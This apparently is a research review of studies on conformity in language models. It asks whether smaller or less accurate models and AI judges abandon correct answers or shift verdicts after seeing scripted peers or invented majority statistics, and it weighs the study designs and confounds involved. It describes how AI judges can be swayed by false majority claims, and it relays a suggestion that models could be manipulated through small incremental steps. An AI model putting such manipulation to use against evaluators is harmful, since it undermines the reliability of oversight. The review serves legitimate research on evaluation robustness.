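Hussain and Nielbo estimate that about 12% of their models' right answers on MMLU were lucky guesses, and up to 57% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. To reduce the effect of guessing, they looked separately at right answers that a model had kept when a single peer contradicted it. A unanimous group of four overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA, compared with 73.4% and 84.0% of the remaining right answers. Less accurate models still conformed more on the answers they had kept, so guessing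 alone doesn't seem to explain that pattern.

This filter is flawed because it selects answers that withstood one peer and then measures how well they withstand four. Anything that makes a model less likely to change its answer on an item also makes that item more likely to pass the filter. Asking each question several times without showing peers' answers, and reordering the options each time, would avoid this. If guesses were independent, requiring three right answers out of three would cut the share of the weak model's accepted answers that are lucky guesses from 27% to about 2%. Real guesses may well repeat, since a model that is guessing can still favour the same option each time, so some lucky guesses would still pass.

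### Floors and ceilings

Verdicts alone don't reveal influence that is too weak to reverse them. Suppose one judge is 60% sure of its answer, another is 95% sure, and each sees a dissenting verdict from a peer with 80% accuracy. Under the log-odds rule, the first judge's confidence in its original answer falls to about 27% and the second's to about 83%. Both judges gave the peer the same weight, but only the first changed its verdict. A strong judge tested on easy items may be as confident as the second judge nearly every time.

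Hu and Qu could see the probability their models gave each option, so they repeated the analysis on items where the model's first answer had a probability below 90%. On these items, wrong answers attributed to no speaker caused harmful revision in 77.3% of cases, compared with 66.5% across all items. A comparison of judges that reports only changed verdicts will therefore partly measure how sure each judge was initially.

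Tests that are too hard cause the opposite problem. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Hussain and Nielbo's models averaged only 9.4% when answering alone. Their accuracy varied so little that the test was unlikely to show whether more accurate models are less swayed by their peers, and the relationship they found was weak. Hussain and Nielbo offer another explanation, that knowing more facts doesn't help a model check any particular one. These data can't show which explanation is right.

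Numerical scores can also fail to show influence. A judge that has already given an essay 1 out of 5 can't lower the score any further, however harsh its peers are.

### Asking the same question a hundred times

In most of these studies, researchers asked many questions once or twice each. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Senthil Rajasekaran and Stylianos Loukas Vasileiou asked a few questions hundreds of times, which shows how much a model's answers vary before it sees any peer's answer.

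The experiment used ten sentences, each with a missing word, in the style of an old American college entrance exam. It tested six frontier models: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model first filled each blank 100 times in its own words, and any word that appeared at least five times counted as one of its preferred words. Another model then supplied words that the first model had never written, with meanings close to, somewhat like, or far from its favourite.

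The researchers next built multiple-choice questions from pairs of these words, plus two filler options. Each model answered each question 100 times alone. It then answered 100 times after seeing the choices of one, two, five or ten invented participants, all of whom picked whichever word of the pair the model had chosen less often alone. If $\hat{s}_0$ is the share of answers that went to that word alone, and $\hat{s}_n$ the share with $n$ participants, the conformity shift is

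$$\Delta_n = \hat{s}_n - \hat{s}_0$$

They also compared the whole distribution of answers across the four options, using the total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_o |p(o) - q(o)|$$

Here $p(o)$ is the share of answers that went to option $o$ when the models answered alone, and $q(o)$ is the share when they answered in the group. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If peers had merely confused the models, answers would have spread to the fillers and the distance would have exceeded the conformity shift. But the models chose a filler in only 583 of 197,976 trials, and the two measures were within two points of each other in nearly 99% of comparisons.

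When the model already used both words, one participant moved 22% of its answers on average, and ten moved 49%. Ten participants moved 30% of answers from the model's favourite word to one of similar meaning, 24% to a looser match, and none to a word with a very different meaning. Going from five participants to ten made little difference. GPT-6 Sol never chose "anxiety" over "dread" when alone, but chose it 96% of the time after five participants did. It never called a soup "disgusting" instead of "delicious", however many participants did.

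Repeating the trials also allows a significance test on each question. With 100 trials per condition and a share near 50%, the shift has a standard error of about seven points. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found a significant shift towards the participants in 31 of the 36 questions that paired two preferred words, and in none of the 60 that paired the favourite with a distant word. Those 60 questions also partly control for disruption, because a group naming a distant word adds just as much text to the prompt.

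These results are less useful for comparing models. With ten participants and two preferred words, the shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but each model answered different questions, drawn from its own vocabulary. The study also included no weak models. And because several words can fit a blank, it can't show whether a revision was harmful.

### What a fair comparison needs

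To compare judges of different capability, a researcher needs to re-ask each judge about the same items with neutral text in place of the peer verdicts. A single correction for all judges won't work when background disruption varies as much as it did between Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

The researcher also has to match the items for difficulty, in one of two reasonable ways. One is to give both judges the same items, which shows how a panel would behave in practice, but the weak judge will be less sure of its answers. The other is to ask each judge every item blind many times and compare the judges only on items that each gets right equally often, say 70% of the time. The weak judge's items will then be easier. If the weak judge is more susceptible in the first comparison but not in the second, its extra susceptibility comes from knowing less about the shared items.

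Finally, the peers should sometimes be right and sometimes wrong, with the same number of peers and the same wording in each case. Soffer and colleagues tested only wrong majorities, so their results can't distinguish a model that weighs advice well from one that ignores it. Comparing the effects of right and wrong peers also requires a neutral baseline. Qu and colleagues report that wrong peers raised harmful revision by 47 percentage points while right peers raised beneficial revision by only 19, and conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. But their baseline favoured the right answer, because three of the six peers gave it and the other three each gave a different wrong one. This makes the harm from wrong peers look larger and the benefit from right peers look smaller. The rates themselves were much closer, at 63% for harmful revision and 52% for beneficial revision,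 and as Qu and colleagues note, the items that a model first gets wrong are probably harder.

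## Do weaker language models give up correct answers more readily?

Smaller language models usually give up correct answers more readily than larger models of the same family. Across families, size is a weak predictor and accuracy is a somewhat better one. The best predictor is how hard a model finds the question. Most of the evidence comes from open models answering exam questions after reading the answers of scripted peers. The models weren't grading anyone else's work, so the results apply only indirectly to AI judges.

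### Smaller models

Soffer and colleagues gave their twelve models nine sets of questions. One was a version of Asch's line task, with the lines drawn as rows of equals signs. Four tested scientific knowledge, and four required several steps of deduction. Before answering, each model saw seven participants choose the same wrong letter. The models adopted that letter 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 32% for Asch's human participants.

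One model accounts for much of that average. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest of the twelve, conformed 40.8% of the time, while none of the others exceeded 16.9%. Without it, the average would be about 10.8%. Its rate on the eight tasks other than the line task was 33.4%, which implies that it followed the majority essentially every time on the line task. The correct answers it gave up there may often have been guesses. When alone, the two smallest models picked the right line 48% of the time on average, and guessing among three lines would give 33%. If they guessed whenever they couldn't tell, more than half of their correct answers came from guessing.

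Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between size and conformity was −0.47. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.82 to +0.15, so larger models may conform much less or no less at all. Conformity rates varied less among the larger models. The four models with 27 billion parameters or more had rates of 20% or less in 34 of their 36 model-task combinations, while the rates for smaller models covered nearly the whole range.

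Size has a clearer effect within a single family, where models share much of their design and training. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested eleven models on 3,299 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each model answered every question alone, and again after six peers had agreed on an answer. In another version, the peers answered correctly in five rounds and then wrongly in the last.

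| Model | Right answers lost when peers are wrong | Right answers lost when peers with a good record are wrong | Wrong answers corrected when peers are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 95.3% | 79.4% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 56.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 61.1% | 54.6% | 70.9% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 35.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 35.3% | 31.5% | 32.3% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 9.2% | 15.6% | 12.0% |
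| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 29.0% |

In all three families, increasing model size from 7 or 8 billion parameters to about 70 billion cut the losses caused by wrong peers by at least two thirds. Increasing it further to 405 billion made no difference.

The peers' good record made all four larger models in the table more likely to follow a wrong answer (though only barely for Qwen2-72B) and all three smaller ones less likely. Deferring to peers with a good record is sensible, but the models had to work out for themselves that the earlier answers were right, which small models are less able to do. Gemma2-27B was an exception and behaved like the small models.

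Weng and colleagues summarise these results with an "independence rate", the share of a model's right answers that it keeps both in the conversation with trusted peers and in the reverse, where peers are wrong for five rounds and then right. The rate rose from 19.6% for Qwen2-7B to 57.6% for Qwen2-72B. It is a poor measure of resistance to peers, because a model can also fail by rejecting a right answer that distrusted peers have just endorsed. Llama3-70B rejected 69.9% of its right answers this way, so its independence rate was only 28.6%, half that of Qwen2-72B. Yet it lost fewer right answers than Qwen2-72B when six peers were simply wrong.

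Size predicts conformity much less well when the models come from different families. Hussain and Nielbo tested 23 models from 19 families, each facing four peers who gave the same wrong answer. On MMLU, conformity rates ranged from 1.8% to 83.7% and had a correlation of only +0.01 with the number of active parameters, the ones a model uses for each word it processes. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, but total size seems to predict conformity no better. Seed-OSS-36B and Qwen3.6-35B are almost equal in total size, but they conformed 58.5% and 3.4% of the time. The smallest model, phi-4 with 14 billion parameters, conformed only 6.0% of the time.

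This doesn't rule out an effect of size. With 23 models, the 95% confidence interval around +0.01 runs from about −0.4 to +0.4, and none of the models is as small as Llama-3.2-3B. But any effect is small compared with the differences between families.

Models of nearly equal size can also have very different harmful revision rates. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, the rate was 18.4% for Gemma-2-9B and 95.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, a larger gap than the one between the smallest and largest models in any family that Weng and colleagues tested.

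The experimental setup matters at least as much. The twelve models that Soffer and colleagues tested included three of the four that Qu and colleagues used, and none of those three gave up more than 16.9% of its right answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave up at most 16.9% in that experiment, 35.3% in the one by Weng and colleagues, and 79.6% in the one by Qu and colleagues, although all three experiments used reasoning puzzles from the same collection.

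Several differences in the prompts could explain this. Qu and colleagues left the model's first answer in the conversation, showed it remarks from six named people, and told it that it could keep or change its answer. Soffer and colleagues started a fresh conversation, listed the peers' choices as bare letters, and instructed the model to be precise and confident. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, found that models conformed more when peers spoke in ordinary sentences than when they gave only a letter. Conformity rates from different experiments shouldn't be used to rank models, since a small model in one study and a large one in another may differ only because of the prompt.

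### Less accurate models

Accuracy predicted conformity better than size did among the 23 models that Hussain and Nielbo tested. The correlation between a model's accuracy when answering alone and its conformity rate was −0.64 on MMLU and −0.49 on the harder science questions of GPQA. The correlations were nearly as strong, at −0.62 and −0.40, among answers that models had kept after one peer disagreed.

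The weaker correlation of −0.45 among the twelve models of Soffer and colleagues doesn't conflict with this, because its confidence interval extends from −0.81 to +0.17. Soffer and colleagues conclude that larger models conform less because they can solve more of the questions. This is plausible, but their twelve models can't establish it, because size and accuracy rise together so closely among them that it is hard to tell which one matters. The 23 models are better suited to separating the two, and there accuracy mattered and size apparently didn't.

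A model with lower average accuracy might be easier to sway on any question, or it might just find more of the questions hard. Comparing models on the same task is one way to tell these apart. When Soffer and colleagues did this with models that answered immediately, less accurate models were no more likely to conform (the average rank correlation within a task was +0.15, which could easily be chance).

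When the models reasoned step by step before answering, average conformity halved to 6.7%, and the differences between weak and strong models became clearer. Larger models now conformed less (a correlation of −0.78), as did models with higher average accuracy (−0.66), and both correlations were statistically significant. Within a task, the correlation between accuracy and conformity moved from +0.15 to −0.42, which was also significant.

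A likely explanation is that a model that must answer immediately has only a guess to weigh against its peers' answers, however capable it is. If it can reason first, a strong model can often derive the answer and see that its peers are wrong, while a weak one may derive nothing useful. AI judges often write out their reasoning before ruling, so the results with reasoning may better predict their behavior. However, the confidence intervals around −0.47 and −0.78 overlap heavily, so the true difference that reasoning makes to the effect of model size could be much smaller.

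### Harder questions

Models are most easily swayed on the questions they find most difficult. Soffer and colleagues tested 108 combinations of model and task, and in fourteen of them the models conformed at a higher rate than humans, who conformed 32% of the time. When answering alone, the models had a median accuracy of 48.5% in those fourteen combinations and 69.0% in the rest.

Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern within a single model. They measured how often Llama-3-8B conformed in each of MMLU's 57 subjects, using only questions it had first answered correctly. The correlation between its accuracy and its conformity across subjects was −0.78. Hussain and Nielbo later averaged results from their 23 models on the same subjects and found a correlation of −0.92. Averaging over many models removes noise, so a stronger correlation is unsurprising. Both correlations partly reflect lucky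 guesses, which are more common in hard subjects.

More direct evidence comes from how sure a model was of each answer. Zhu and colleagues recorded the probability that each model gave its first choice, then tested the model with peer groups of different sizes. The probability was higher on questions where the model never followed its peers than on those where it followed them at least once. Hu and Qu similarly found that wrong answers did more damage when a model's first choice had a probability below 90%.

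Models also gave up correct answers more often on questions where they had little to reason from. On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, the models Hussain and Nielbo tested gave up 77.5% of their correct answers when the answer was a number, 74.4% when it was a date, and 59.8% when it was a person. A model can sometimes recall other facts that support a name, but it usually can't check a date it is unsure of.

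Experiments with images allow tighter control over difficulty. In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) gave vision models three tasks: matching lines, matching colours and comparing numbers of dots. They could make the colour task harder by bringing the two colours closer together, so the definition of difficulty did not depend on any model's performance. For Qwen2.5 32B, the rank correlation between difficulty and conformity was 0.97. Larger models conformed less on easy images but remained vulnerable on those at the limit of what they could distinguish.

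This roughly compares models on questions they find equally hard, and the result suggests that much of a large model's apparent steadiness comes from finding fewer questions hard. But Bellina and colleagues measured conformity as the probability of a wrong answer after peers had answered. A model makes more mistakes on hard images anyway, so some of the rise in measured conformity with difficulty may have nothing to do with the peers.

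Bellina and colleagues also report that a model's confidence had no consistent effect once difficulty was held fixed. This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, but the two studies measured confidence differently. Bellina and colleagues used the raw score, or logit, that a model gave the correct option. A model's probability of choosing an option depends on the gap between that option's score and the others, so a model can give the right answer a high score and still be nearly as likely to choose a wrong one.

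A formula from De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, separates the pull of the peers from a model's own leaning. They simulated groups of 50 copies of a model, in which one copy at a time saw how many of the others supported each of two opinions and then chose between them. If $m$ is the share supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, the probability of choosing the first was close to

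$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\big\}$$

for almost all of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions they tried. Here $\beta$ measures how strongly the model follows a majority and $h$ how far it leans towards the first opinion anyway. In terms of log-odds, this is

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = 2\beta m + 2\beta h$$

so the peers' influence and the model's own leaning simply add, much as separate verdicts do under the log-odds rule.

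Suppose $\beta$ is 2 and all the peers back the second opinion. A model whose leaning $h$ is 0.5 will choose the first opinion 12% of the time, while one whose leaning is 1.2 will choose it 69% of the time. The first model looks far easier to sway, even though $\beta$ is the same for both.

A larger model can give way to a majority more readily than a smaller one. On one contested political question, De Marzo and colleagues started groups with 90% of members holding the view that the model tended not to favour. Groups of Gemma 3 27B nearly always stayed with that view, while groups of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B moved away from it. The question was a matter of opinion, so the result doesn't show which model would better defend a correct answer.

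### One dissenting peer

One peer who gives the correct answer sometimes helps a large model but does little for a small one. Soffer and colleagues replaced some of the seven wrong peers with allies who gave the correct answer. The table shows the share of correct answers that the models abandoned for the wrong one.

| Allies among seven peers | 4B parameters or fewer (2 models) | 7B to 14B (6 models) | 27B or more (4 models) |
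|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

The large models improved with every ally. The others barely improved until they had three allies, when the wrong peers outnumbered the allies by only four to three. Five of the twelve models conformed more with one ally than with none, and all five had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B had the largest increase, at 9.6 percentage points. With one ally, larger models tended to conform less, and the correlation of −0.68 is statistically significant even with twelve models.

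Waiting for the third ally may be reasonable. Suppose a model treats every peer as independent and as accurate as itself. With two allies, the right answer has three votes, including the model's own, against five, so the model should still follow the majority. With three allies the vote is tied at four each, and with four allies the right answer wins. The smaller models' conformity fell at around three to four allies, although they followed the majority far less often than they would have by strictly counting votes. The large models behaved more as though their own answer counted for several votes, which is sensible for a model that is usually right.

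Asch's human participants responded to a single ally much more than a count of the votes would justify, probably because having an ally made it less awkward to disagree with the group.

Two other studies of fairly large models also found that dissenting peers reduce conformity. When Hussain and Nielbo replaced one of four wrong peers with a right one, conformity fell from 22.8% to 15.3% on MMLU and from 71.0% to 54.9% on SimpleQA. In Bellina and colleagues' colour task, a 32-billion-parameter model conformed markedly less when a fifth of its peers answered correctly, and hardly at all when half did. The evidence that small models need more allies comes mainly from Soffer and colleagues' experiment. One of its two smallest models was the outlier Llama-3.2-3B, so the pattern in the six medium-sized models is more informative.

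With step-by-step reasoning, the smallest models started at a lower rate, 14.3%, which fell more gradually, to 9.9% with four allies. No model's conformity rose by more than 1.2 points when the first ally appeared.

### When the peers are right

A model that gives up right answers easily may also correct its mistakes easily. In experiments by Weng and colleagues, Qwen2-7B copied its peers almost regardless of its own first answer, abandoning 95.3% of its right answers when they were wrong and correcting 98.7% of its wrong answers when they were right.

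The larger models were more selective. Qwen2-72B followed right peers about 1.9 times as often as wrong ones, Llama3-70B about 2.4 times and Llama3.1-405B about 2.9 times. For the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.2. The two rates in each ratio come from different questions, those the model initially got wrong and those it got right. The ratios still measure whether a model holds its right answers more firmly than its wrong ones, which an evaluator must do to defer well.

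How selectively models defer also depends on the questions. On MMLU, the models Hussain and Nielbo tested gave up 25.1% of their right answers when peers were wrong and accepted 59.6% of corrections, about 2.4 times the rate. On GPQA, where their average accuracy was only 36.9%, the figures were 58.9% and 70.0%, and on SimpleQA they were 82.2% and 94.3%. The models deferred more on material they knew less about, which is sensible, but they were also worse at telling which of their answers to give up.

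More accurate models were somewhat less likely to accept corrections. Across the 23 models, MMLU accuracy correlated at −0.42 with the share of corrections accepted. The correlation was weaker on GPQA and could be due to chance. Some of this resistance may be reasonable, because when a model is usually right, a peer that disagrees with it is more likely to be wrong. Even so, choosing the models that best resist wrong peers may also mean choosing ones that are harder to correct.

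Qu and colleagues found that wrong peers mislead models more than right peers correct them, but differences in question difficulty complicate this finding. Another of their results avoids this problem by using only questions that their four small models first got wrong. On these questions, unanimous peers were no more persuasive when they were right than when they were wrong. The models switched to the right answer in about 53% of cases when all six peers gave it, and to a wrong answer in about 57% when all six gave that. The second figure understates the influence of wrong peers, because they sometimes gave the wrong answer that the model already had.

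Switches from one wrong answer to another also harm a panel. Models that were wrong in different ways would have split their votes, but after seeing a wrong majority, many of them agree on the same mistake, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

### Frontier models

There is less evidence on the strongest models. Weng and colleagues tested GPT-4o, then one of the leading commercial models, and found that it gave up 24.4% of its correct answers when its peers were wrong. That was more than twice the rate for Llama3.1-70B, so a strong commercial model was not necessarily steadier than an open one. Cheaper commercial models also differ from each other. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) asked models yes-or-no opinion questions and told them what share of their peers disagreed with them. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than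 70% disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini could change when fewer than half did.

The most recent test is *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*. When the group chose a word far in meaning from a model's own favourite, none of the six frontier models shifted by more than two percentage points on average. They followed the group much more readily when undecided between two words they already used. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, who ran the study, suggest that someone could exploit this to manipulate a model through a series of small, plausible steps instead of asking for one large change.

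A judge may be just as undecided when it compares two good answers or considers whether a subtle flaw should lower the score. A more capable judge would find fewer such cases difficult. But scalable oversight deliberately gives judges work that is hard for them, so even a capable model may be as unsure as a small model is on ordinary questions.

Newer open models can be much less steady on unfamiliar material. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, gave up only 3.4% of its right answers on MMLU, but 23.9% on GPQA and 43.8% on SimpleQA. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, especially on GPQA, but a model's record on easy questions was still a poor guide to its behavior on hard ones. Yi-1.5-34B, the steadiest of the 23 models on both multiple-choice tests, gave up 63.0% of its right answers on SimpleQA.

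## Do weaker AI judges shift more when they see other verdicts?

Experiments on AI judges haven't found that weaker ones consistently shift more when they see other verdicts. Some of the largest shifts came from leading commercial models, while some small open models barely shifted. The experiments with exam questions showed a clearer pattern, with smaller models usually giving up correct answers more readily than larger ones in the same family.

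This might be because grading differs from answering exam questions. A judge often has to choose between two decent answers or pick a score on a scale, and it may have nothing definite to check its choice against. A strong judge can then be almost as undecided as a weak one.

### Invented majorities

The early experiments used bandwagon cues. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) had 16 models compare pairs of answers to 50 questions. They added a made-up statistic to the prompt, for example that 85% of people believed one answer was better, and counted how often each judge chose that answer. Most judges chose it more than 70% of the time.

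Size didn't predict which judges followed the statistic. ChatGPT, listed at 175 billion parameters, chose the favoured answer 86% of the time, compared with 54% for Mistral and 95% for MPT, which both have 7 billion. Falcon, with 40 billion, chose it 28% of the time. Four other models often failed to give a valid verdict, so their scores mean little.

These scores are also hard to interpret. Koo and colleagues compare them with the 25% that random choices would score, apparently because each pair appeared twice, in both orders, and only a consistent choice counted. But a judge that ignored the statistic and always picked the better answer would score about 50%, if the statistic was equally likely to favour either answer. The human judges scored 47%, which may mean they were hardly influenced. GPT-4 scored 0%, so it apparently avoided the answer the statistic favoured, even when that answer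 was better.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) improved on this in *Justice or Prejudice?* by also asking each judge the same question again without any cue. The table shows how often six judges changed their verdicts on pairs of responses from preference datasets, which record the response people liked better in each pair. The last column gives the rate after subtracting changes that occurred without a cue.

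| Judge | Changed when asked again | Changed after a majority claim | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 8.5% | 39.0% | 30.5 points |
| ChatGPT | 9.4% | 31.2% | 21.8 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 14.4% | 36.2% | 21.8 points |
| GLM-4 | 11.6% | 31.0% | 19.4 points |
| Qwen2-72B | 9.6% | 29.0% | 19.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 20.9% | 13.4 points |

Claude 3.5 shifted most, although it was generally the steadiest of the six across the twelve biases that Ye and colleagues tested. It was also the most accurate, at 74.5%, in a separate test of step-by-step reasoning on preference data. ChatGPT was the least accurate in that test, at 56.0%, but its shift was close to the average. The majority test used only 150 pairs, so each figure in the third column has a margin of error of seven or eight points, and only the gap between Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o is clearly more than chance. Changing the size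 of the claimed majority made little difference overall.

Newer judges seem to resist this cue better. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) used the same framework, but the claimed majority always favored the worse response. One of two judges from 2024 changed 15 verdicts per 100 beyond chance. The other changed between one and six, as did all five judges from 2026. However, five of the eight "typed decision models", the cheap judges the paper mainly studies, changed clearly more than five per 100.

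Some recent models still make many mistakes when a majority claim is present. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), the judge that did best with such a claim, Kimi-K2.5, was right 87.5% of the time. The other 12.5% includes any mistakes it would have made without the claim.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, so one might expect them to notice when a majority is wrong. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* with two pairs of related models. The first pair was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same family. The second was Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model, and R1-70B, a version of it trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. The fifth judge was GPT-4o, another ordinary model.

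The judges worked on eight sets of 100 items. Four sets contained pairs of responses, with the one people preferred marked in the data. The other four contained factual questions in maths, chemistry, history and psychology, each with ten options. Wang and colleagues measured each judge's accuracy, then added a false statement that most people favoured a wrong answer, for example that 90% believed option A was better. They ran everything three times and averaged the results. The table shows the mean of those averages across the four sets of each kind.

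| Judge | Preference pairs, blind | Preference pairs, exposed | Factual questions, blind | Factual questions, exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 66% | 66% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74% | 37% | 55% | 56% |
| R1-70B (reasoning) | 68% | 40% | 55% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71% | 39% | 64% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 70% | 50% | 83% | 81% |

The false majority greatly reduced most judges' accuracy on the preference pairs. Llama 3.3 did worst on the Emerton-DPO set, where its accuracy fell from 75% to 19%. With two options, 19% is far below chance, so Llama was choosing the majority's answer about four times out of five.

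Reasoning did not stop judges from being swayed. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on Emerton-DPO fell from 73% to 37%, and both reasoning models lost far more accuracy on preference pairs than GPT-4o did. In Wang and colleagues' averages, though, each reasoning model lost less accuracy than its closest ordinary relative. DeepSeek-R1 lost about 20 points against 32 for DeepSeek-V3, and R1-70B lost 28 against 37 for Llama 3.3. Reasoning therefore probably helped somewhat, although Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models were no more robust than ordinary ones. It probably helped less than whatever else made GPT-4o different.

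*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) made a cleaner comparison by turning reasoning on and off in the same model. With reasoning on, the judge was steadier under every bias tested, including the bandwagon cue.

Blind accuracy on the preference pairs did not predict how much a judge would be swayed. All five judges were right between 68% and 74% of the time when judging blind, but they lost between 7 and 37 points when they saw other verdicts. Llama 3.3 had the highest blind accuracy and lost the most.

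On the factual questions, no judge's average accuracy changed by more than about three points. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models resist majorities better on factual material, partly because DeepSeek-R1 was the most accurate judge after exposure, but it was also by far the most accurate before. In maths, its accuracy fell the most of the five judges, from 92% to 82%, while GPT-4o's rose from 55% to 56%. The reasoning models' figures may also contain a mistake, because each model has identical results for history and psychology, although its accuracy in the two subjects differed in the paper's other tests.

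Changes in accuracy can also understate the influence. A judge that moves from one wrong option to the majority's wrong option has been swayed, but its accuracy stays the same. GPT-4o changed 63% of its chemistry answers after exposure, while its accuracy fell by only ten points. Some of those changes may have been towards the majority, and others may have been ordinary inconsistency. Wang and colleagues didn't include a condition that repeated the questions without the exposure, so their results can't separate the two.

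One likely reason a false majority matters so much for preferences and so little for facts is that majority opinion is much better evidence about preferences. Wang and colleagues counted a verdict on a preference pair as right if it matched the response that people had preferred, so if 90% of people really did prefer option A, option A would very probably be the right verdict. A judge with 70% accuracy should follow a claim like that unless it has reason to doubt it. By contrast, what most people believe about a hard chemistry question is weak evidence of the correct answer. The judges that lost the most accuracy on preferences may therefore have been too trusting of the prompt, rather than unable to compare two responses.

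DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning fits this interpretation. In one example, it first noted that two answers contained the same facts. It then took the fact that 90% of people preferred the first answer as a sign that it had missed something, and looked for an advantage. It settled on the first answer's extra context, a criterion it had not used before considering the majority. Treating the majority as a clue was reasonable, but the written verdict presented the preference as a finding about the answers, so a later judge reading it would treat it as independent evidence.

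### One answer, rated with and without its peers

In the bandwagon tests, the judge learned only that a majority existed. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, showed judges what individual peers had written. This is closer to grading a system of several models working together, where the judge may read their whole exchange along with the final answer.

Guerra and colleagues tested AI judges using 500 questions from each of three question sets. An AI model answered each question in one to three sentences, then read the views of six named people and answered again. The six were all right, all wrong in the same way, or evenly split. A judge rated the second answer for truthfulness from 1 to 5, once without seeing the six views and once with them. Because the answer was identical both times, a systematic difference between the ratings had to come from the judge's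 reaction to those views. Four small open models judged answers from all three sets, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini also judged the answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

To summarise each judge's reaction in one number, they fitted a statistical model in which the judge's tendency to give a high rating, $\mu$, is

$$\mu = \alpha_j(\theta_i - \beta_j) + \gamma_j d_i$$

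Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of answer $i$, $\beta_j$ is judge $j$'s severity, and $\alpha_j$ is how sharply that judge separates good answers from bad ones. The last term applies only when the judge sees the peers' verdicts. The value of $d_i$ is +1 if all six peers are right, 0 if they are split and −1 if all six are wrong. So $\gamma_j$ is positive if the judge rates answers higher after seeing right verdicts and lower after seeing wrong ones, and negative if it does the opposite.

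| Judge | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.64 | +0.32 | +0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.01 | +0.26 | +0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.45 |
| GPT-4o | −0.10 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.17 | not tested | not tested |

Suppose a judge has a 50% chance of rating a particular answer above 4 when blind. With Mistral's value on TruthfulQA, the odds of a rating above any given level are multiplied by 1.9 when the peers are right and divided by 1.9 when they are wrong, so the 50% chance becomes about 65% or 35%. With Gemma's value, it becomes about 42% when the peers are right and 58% when they are wrong.

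The judges therefore moved in opposite directions, with no clear order by capability. Mistral and Gemma are similar in size, but one had the largest positive value and the other the largest negative value. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini had negative values that look modest, and two of the much smaller models also had negative values. Guerra and colleagues estimated each value in a separate statistical model using a subset of the data, and they warn against comparing magnitudes across those models, so only the signs can safely be compared.

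$\gamma$ doesn't measure agreement with peers, so a positive value doesn't necessarily mean conformity, nor a negative one resistance. Suppose six people claim that swallowed gum stays in the body for years. A judge that believes them will lower its rating of an answer that says the gum passes through normally, and raise its rating of one that repeats the myth. Both changes follow the peers, but they push $\gamma$ in opposite directions because the formula depends on whether the peers were right, not on whether the answer agreed with them.

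Most answers in the experiment probably did not repeat the wrong claim. On TruthfulQA, when all the peers were wrong, a separate classifier estimated an average probability of 33% that an answer supported that claim. A judge that trusts its peers would therefore tend to produce a positive value, as Mistral did. Gemma's negative value might come from contrast, since a decent answer looks better beside six false answers than beside six correct ones. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

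A $\gamma$ value near zero doesn't prove that a judge ignored its peers either. The formula has no term for a judge becoming harsher after seeing its peers' views, whether or not those views are right. Qwen2.5-7B may have reacted to the peers on TruthfulQA in a way that $\gamma$ doesn't capture.

Qu and colleagues had tested the same four open models on answering questions, and found that Qwen2.5-7B copied its peers almost every time while Gemma-2-9B mostly ignored them. When the models acted as judges on TruthfulQA, Qwen's value was close to zero and Gemma's was clearly different from zero. The measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but how much a model conforms when answering questions may be a poor predictor of how it grades.

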